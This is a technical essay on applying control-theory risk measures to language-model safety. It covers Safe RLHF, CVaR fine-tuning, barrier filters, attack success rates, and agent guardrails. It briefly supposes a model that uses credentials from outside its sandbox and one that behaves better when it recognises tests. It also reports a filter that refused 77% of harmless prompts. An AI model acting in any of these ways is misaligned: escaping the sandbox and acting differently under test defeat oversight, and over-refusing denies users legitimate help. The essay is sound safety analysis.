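*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) develops bounds of this kind for CVaR that include the error from using a finite number of samples. This sampling error, η, adds to ε. With 10,000 simulated runs, η is 1.2% at 95% confidence, and the bound for policy A rises further to about 50. If ε and η together exceed the tail level, the bound equals the maximum loss and is therefore useless.

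CVaR's built-in protection against wrong probabilities doesn't cover outcomes that the simulator leaves out, such as a fall down stairs. A limit ε on the discrepancy between simulation and reality does cover such a fall, if it happens in at most a share ε of real runs and the assumed maximum loss is large enough to include the damage.

Kishida (2023), in *A Risk-Aware Control*, guards against a wrong distribution in another way. The controller limits the worst CVaR over all disturbance distributions with a given mean and covariance. For a loss that depends linearly on the disturbance, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this worst case is

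μ + σ · √(1/α − 1)

Cantelli's inequality gives the same expression for a chance constraint. Kishida notes that, for such losses, limiting the worst-case CVaR is equivalent to limiting the worst-case probability of exceeding the threshold. The choice between VaR and CVaR makes no difference here, because the family of distributions includes those with the most unfavourable tails.

At α = 5% the multiplier is 4.36, compared with 2.06 for a normal distribution. If the balancing robot's gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the filter has to allow for a disturbance of 0.436 instead of 0.206, and the largest set it can keep the robot in shrinks from |x| ≤ 3.97 to |x| ≤ 2.82. The mean and covariance have to be right. If the standard deviation is really 0.15, the set shrinks to |x| ≤ 1.73. For sets with flat sides, the controller only has to solve a quadratic program at each step, although a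 valid action may not exist.

For a robust invariant set, the designer allows for model error by planning for larger disturbances and a range of dynamics. If the balancing robot's tilt grows by a factor g per step and gusts reach strength w, the largest robust set is

|x| ≤ (1 − w)/(g − 1)

A designer who allows for g = 1.25 and w = 0.35 at once has to accept 2.6 instead of 3.5. In return, the guarantee covers every combination of errors within these limits, including gusts that have zero probability under the model, but not gusts above 0.35.

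The limit on the gusts therefore needs separate evidence. Suppose the engineer uses the strongest gust in a million recorded steps, or five and a half hours at 50 steps per second. If gusts are independent, then by the 3/n rule, the probability that the next gust is stronger could be as high as 3 in a million. Over 10,000 steps, the probability of a stronger gust could be as high as 3%. Even with a flawless proof of invariance, the engineer can then claim only that the robot stays in its set for 200 seconds with probability of at least 97%, at 95% confidence. A stronger claim needs a physical reason why gusts can't exceed the limit, for example that the robot works in a closed hall with fans of known power.

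## How the definitions apply to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and a run is one complete response. The model is the policy, since it gives a probability for every possible next token.

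The definitions are in one respect easier to apply to language models than to robots. Once a token has been chosen, the next state is certain, because it is the old text with that token added. All the randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's sampling, and an engineer can compute the exact probability of any response. The loss, however, is harder to measure. A sensor can measure the height of a humanoid robot's base, but whether a text is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers mostly leave to a second neural network trained on human ratings.

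The text alone also contains too little information to serve as the state once somebody acts on it. An instruction to buy a television can be harmless or ruinous, depending on the buyer's bank balance. For agents, which use a language model to take actions, *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the outside world in the state and defines failure by outcomes.

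| | Response to a prompt | Agent acting in the world |
|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far | Bank balance, web page, position of a car; the agent sees only a description |
| Action | The next token | A whole message or command |
| Next state | Certain | Depends on websites, machines and people |
| Loss | Score from another model | Distance from failure, e.g. dollars left in the budget |
| Allowed set | Texts that score below a threshold | States of the world outside the failure set |

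### Limiting expected harm

The expected-cost constraint was the first of these definitions to be applied to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to earn a higher reward. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which uses separate comparisons of helpfulness and harmfulness to train a reward model and a cost model. The language model then maximises its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit d, using a Lagrange multiplier that is adjusted during training, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes.

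Chaudhary and colleagues object that, under a limit on the average score, good scores can offset bad ones. This problem is worse than in robotics because the cost model can give harmless responses negative scores. Suppose a harmless response scores −5, a harmful one scores 15, and the limit is 0. The constraint then allows 25% of responses to be harmful. If the harmless responses become more innocuous and score −10, it allows 40%. Boole's bound, which turned an expected count of unsafe steps into a bound on the probability of failure, also fails here because it requires scores that are never negative.

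Later methods mostly change how the limit is enforced. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead of the adjustable multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and provides one. This guarantee covers the trained model as a whole, so individual responses can still be harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model writes, without changing its weights. It also describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original formulation as the standard one.

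### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the average with CVaR. In each round, their method generates a batch of responses to different prompts and updates the model only on the responses with the lowest reward. It gradually shrinks the share of responses it uses, as Greenberg and colleagues do.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to complete film reviews positively and to continue offensive text without toxicity, using both ordinary RLHF and a risk-averse version. On the hardest film prompts, the average negativity score was 2.61 for the original model, 1.16 after ordinary RLHF and 0.44 after the risk-averse version. The difference between the two fine-tuning methods is uncertain, because there were three training runs and the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51. The improvement on toxicity was smaller but much clearer relative to the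 variation between runs.

However, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated these figures by selecting the worst *prompts* and averaging the scores of the responses to them, which does not give the CVaR of the responses. If a model answered a friendly question with abuse once in a thousand times, these figures would not show it.

The same ambiguity affects the training objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Consider two hypothetical models, each with a loss of 100 in 1% of all responses and 0 otherwise. The first always fails on 1% of prompts, and the second fails in 1% of its responses to any prompt. If we pool all responses, both have a CVaR of 20 at the 5% level. The per-prompt average is 1 for the first model and 20 for the second. Yet an attacker only has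 to find one of the first model's bad prompts to make it fail at will.

Liu and colleagues feed the tail level into some of the network's parameters and train at several levels at once, so that the user can adjust the caution of a single model. Their main tests use Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters, and compare their model with models trained at one fixed level using Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Lower values are better throughout the table.

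| Training | Harm cost, worst 20% | Harm cost, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 2.38 | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Worst 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Worst 50% | −5.75 | −9.10 | 0.174 | 0.083 |
| Worst 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Adjustable | −8.54 | −9.19 | 0.105 | 0.083 |

The toxicity columns show why the tail level matters. Over the worst 80% of responses, the trained models are nearly equal. Over the worst 20%, the model trained on almost all responses is nearly three times as toxic as the one trained on the worst 10%. The first model offsets this on the responses between the two cutoffs, where the figures imply an average toxicity of about 0.03, against 0.08 for the second. The adjustable model does about as well as a specialised one at each level.

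All of this depends on the scoring models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these are imperfect proxies for human judgement and that training against them can produce superficial improvements. As a check, they had a different language model rate the responses, and its ratings broadly confirmed the ranking, but they did not use human raters.

Errors in the ratings matter more for CVaR than for an average. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives K comparisons, of which an adversary may reverse up to C. They bound the regret, which is the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithms and smaller terms, the bound is

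(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ measures how strongly preferences respond to it. Moving from the plain average to a tail level of 5% multiplies the first term by √20, or about 4.5, and the second by 20. The reason is the adversary in the definition of CVaR, who may multiply the probability of a bad run by 1/α and thereby also multiplies any error in its score.

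Their remedy is to give less weight to comparisons involving features on which the learner still has little data, because false labels do the most damage there. In simulations with 6,000 comparisons, 20 of them reversed, and a tail level of 20%, this cut the regret from about 5,400 to about 2,650. A third version, which made no allowance for false labels, sometimes had less regret than the other two, but with 80 reversals its confidence set excluded the true reward in every trial. The method requires an upper limit on the number of false labels to be set in advance. It was tested on a problem with two steps and nine possible controllers, not on a language model.

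### A safety budget for each response

Almost-sure constraints limit the safety cost of every response instead of the average cost. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Sauté RL method to text, so that each token's safety cost reduces the remaining budget. Costs must not be negative here either, or a long harmless introduction would offset the cost of a harmful ending.

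The program InferenceGuard leaves the language model unchanged. It builds a response one block of tokens at a time, sampling several continuations and keeping the most promising. When it can score only complete responses, it uses a small critic network to predict, from the model's internal state and the remaining budget, whether the finished response will stay within budget. It heavily penalises continuations predicted to exceed the budget.

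As in Sauté RL, the almost-sure guarantee in the paper's title requires an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty, a learned critic and a limited number of samples, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. With a budget of 10, it kept 91.04% of responses within the limit for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which does.

If the perfect score covers all 3,400 test prompts and we count them as independent runs, the failure rate is below about 0.09% at 95% confidence. But a failure here means a total above 10 according to the cost model, and the search was trying to keep that same total down. Ji and colleagues also observe that the highest totals lie just under the budget, so the search uses most of its budget. Whether a response with a cost of 9.9 is acceptable depends entirely on how the cost model is calibrated. Ji and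 colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

### Barrier functions inside the model

Subtracting a toxicity classifier's score from the highest permitted score gives a candidate barrier function, since the result is non-negative exactly on the allowed set. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports a theorem that, under mild technical conditions, a toxicity classifier defines a barrier function for almost every choice of the language model's weights if a controller can adjust one extra token placed before the prompt.

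*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin to this kind of filter. The margin can compensate for errors in the classifier. For example, if the toxicity limit is 0.5, the margin is 0.05 and the smooth approximation of the classifier is off by at most 0.02, the original classifier's score stays at or below 0.47.

The guarantee is narrower than it sounds, because "almost every" allows exceptions that depend on the state. An engineer therefore still has to check the weights of the model in question. The proof also treats the layers of the network as continuous time, so staying in the set for all time means staying in it through the layers, whereas a robot stays in its set through successive actions. Singh and colleagues do not model separate layers or the sampling of tokens, and they state that their guarantees do not cover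 the behaviour of a deployed model.

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical version. They trained a network to separate a language model's internal states during safe responses from those during unsafe ones. While the model writes, a filter checks the state at each token and, if it is on the unsafe side, makes a small correction towards the safe side. The table gives the attack success rate before and after adding the filter, and the accuracy on school mathematics problems.

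| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The harmful requests in the first column were absent from the training data, but the attacks used the same nine methods that had produced that data. The adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses in the defended model, was new. Gemma's results show that the first figure is a poor guide to the second. Qwen's accuracy in mathematics fell by almost half, which contradicts the claim that the filter preserves mathematical ability. A stronger correction reduced the adaptive attack's success rate against Qwen to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless test prompts.

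Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition, assuming that the filter can move the internal state in any direction by any amount. Under that assumption, practically any smooth set is control invariant, so the proof is easy. The substantive question is whether the learned set corresponds to safe text. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on this correspondence and does not extend to the text itself.

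In a conversation, the user's messages are the disturbance. *NBF-LLM*, a method by Hu and colleagues that *TRACE* (2026) describes, learns a barrier function over a summary of the dialogue and blocks turns that would lead the dialogue into the unsafe region. It was trained on about 4,000 dialogues in which four automated attack methods tried to manipulate GPT-3.5-turbo, and *TRACE* applies it to a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Robust invariance requires a bound on the disturbance, but there is no physical limit on what a user can write.

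### Guardrails for agents

Pandya and colleagues come closer to the original meaning of a safe set, because they ask whether an agent can still avoid failure later. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns from simulated outcomes how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on. When the agent proposes an action that would make failure unavoidable, ReGuard replaces that action with another.

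In a simulated driving task, the agent reads a description of the road and chooses how to steer. When ReGuard drove, it crashed or left the road in 18.8% of runs. A controller with direct access to the car's position failed in 13.2% of runs, and GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, failed in 68.2%. ReGuard was good at recognising actions it could recover from, but it caught only 56% of the actions it couldn't recover from. In a shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept the total under $50 from seven of eight starting carts.

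The driving task also shows a weakness of guardrails that only refuse. A monitor that blocked dangerous actions without replacing them had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it intervened. Its success rate was no better than the unprotected agent's. A real car keeps moving when its driver does not steer, so the safety analysis has to cover the consequences of refusal as it does those of any other action.

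When the system only gives advice, the human becomes part of the dynamics. With a second language model playing the driver, ReGuard's advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, it reduced the rate from 67.8% to 57.1%. Any guarantee for ReGuard would therefore depend on a model of how people respond.

### How to read a laboratory's failure rate

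Developers usually publish failure rates without using any of these definitions. In an invented example, a laboratory tests a new model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. The model uses credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the laboratory's previous model and 39% for an older one.

Such a figure estimates the probability that a chance constraint bounds, for the scenarios in the test. If each rate came from 1,000 independent scenarios, the 95% interval for 3.1% would run from about 2.1% to 4.4%. The improvement over the older model would then be too large to attribute to sampling error, but the difference from the previous model would not.

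The failure rate does not reflect severity, since opening a stray file and using a stolen password each count as one failure. If the loss is M in every failed scenario and 0 in the others, the VaR at 5% is 0, because only 3.1% of scenarios fail, while the CVaR is 0.031 × M/0.05 = 0.62M. Calculating a numerical CVaR therefore requires choosing a value for M.

It also does not extend to long use. If every task carried an independent 3.1% risk, the chance of at least one failure would be 47% over 20 tasks and 96% over 100. However, the example's sandbox is weaker than a normal one, so the 3.1% rate may overstate the risk in ordinary work. The failures may also cluster in a few kinds of scenario that some users meet daily and others never meet.

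Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognised half of the scenarios as tests and never failed in those. A measured failure rate of 3.1% would then correspond to 6.2% in the scenarios it did not recognise. If it recognised all of them, the results would give no information about its behaviour outside tests, however many scenarios were used. This problem does not arise with the gusts that disturb a robot, which are the same whether or not it is being tested, and none of the sample-size rules allow for it.

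### Discipline or false precision

One reason to apply the definitions to language models is that they make vague claims checkable. "Safe in the worst case" could refer to the worst prompts, the worst responses to each prompt or the worst responses overall, and these differ by a factor of 20 in the example of two hypothetical models with the same failure rate. A method described as "almost surely safe" exceeds its budget in 9% of responses. Finding either result required a stated loss, limit and distribution of prompts.

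The opposing view is that the mathematics gives a false impression of precision, because nobody knows how to specify the quantity it is applied to. A proof about a toxicity score can be correct even if the score misses politely worded instructions for a crime, and a stronger optimiser will find such gaps faster.

An experiment by Pandya and colleagues indicates that results can depend heavily on the specification. They trained two steering policies to choose safe actions one at a time, using the same definition of safety and the same type of training. The policy that learned from labels by the controller with full access to the simulated world failed in 16.2% of runs. The policy that learned from the verdicts of a language model acting as judge failed in 55.6%.

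The formal approach is better suited to harms that software can observe, such as money spent, files deleted or credentials used. An engineer can define the allowed set and count departures from it, although Pandya and colleagues point out that many tasks still lack a simulator with reliable safety signals. For harms that depend on what a text means, a limit on VaR, CVaR or the state limits only the scoring model's output, so the evidence for safety can be no stronger than the evidence that the scores are correct.
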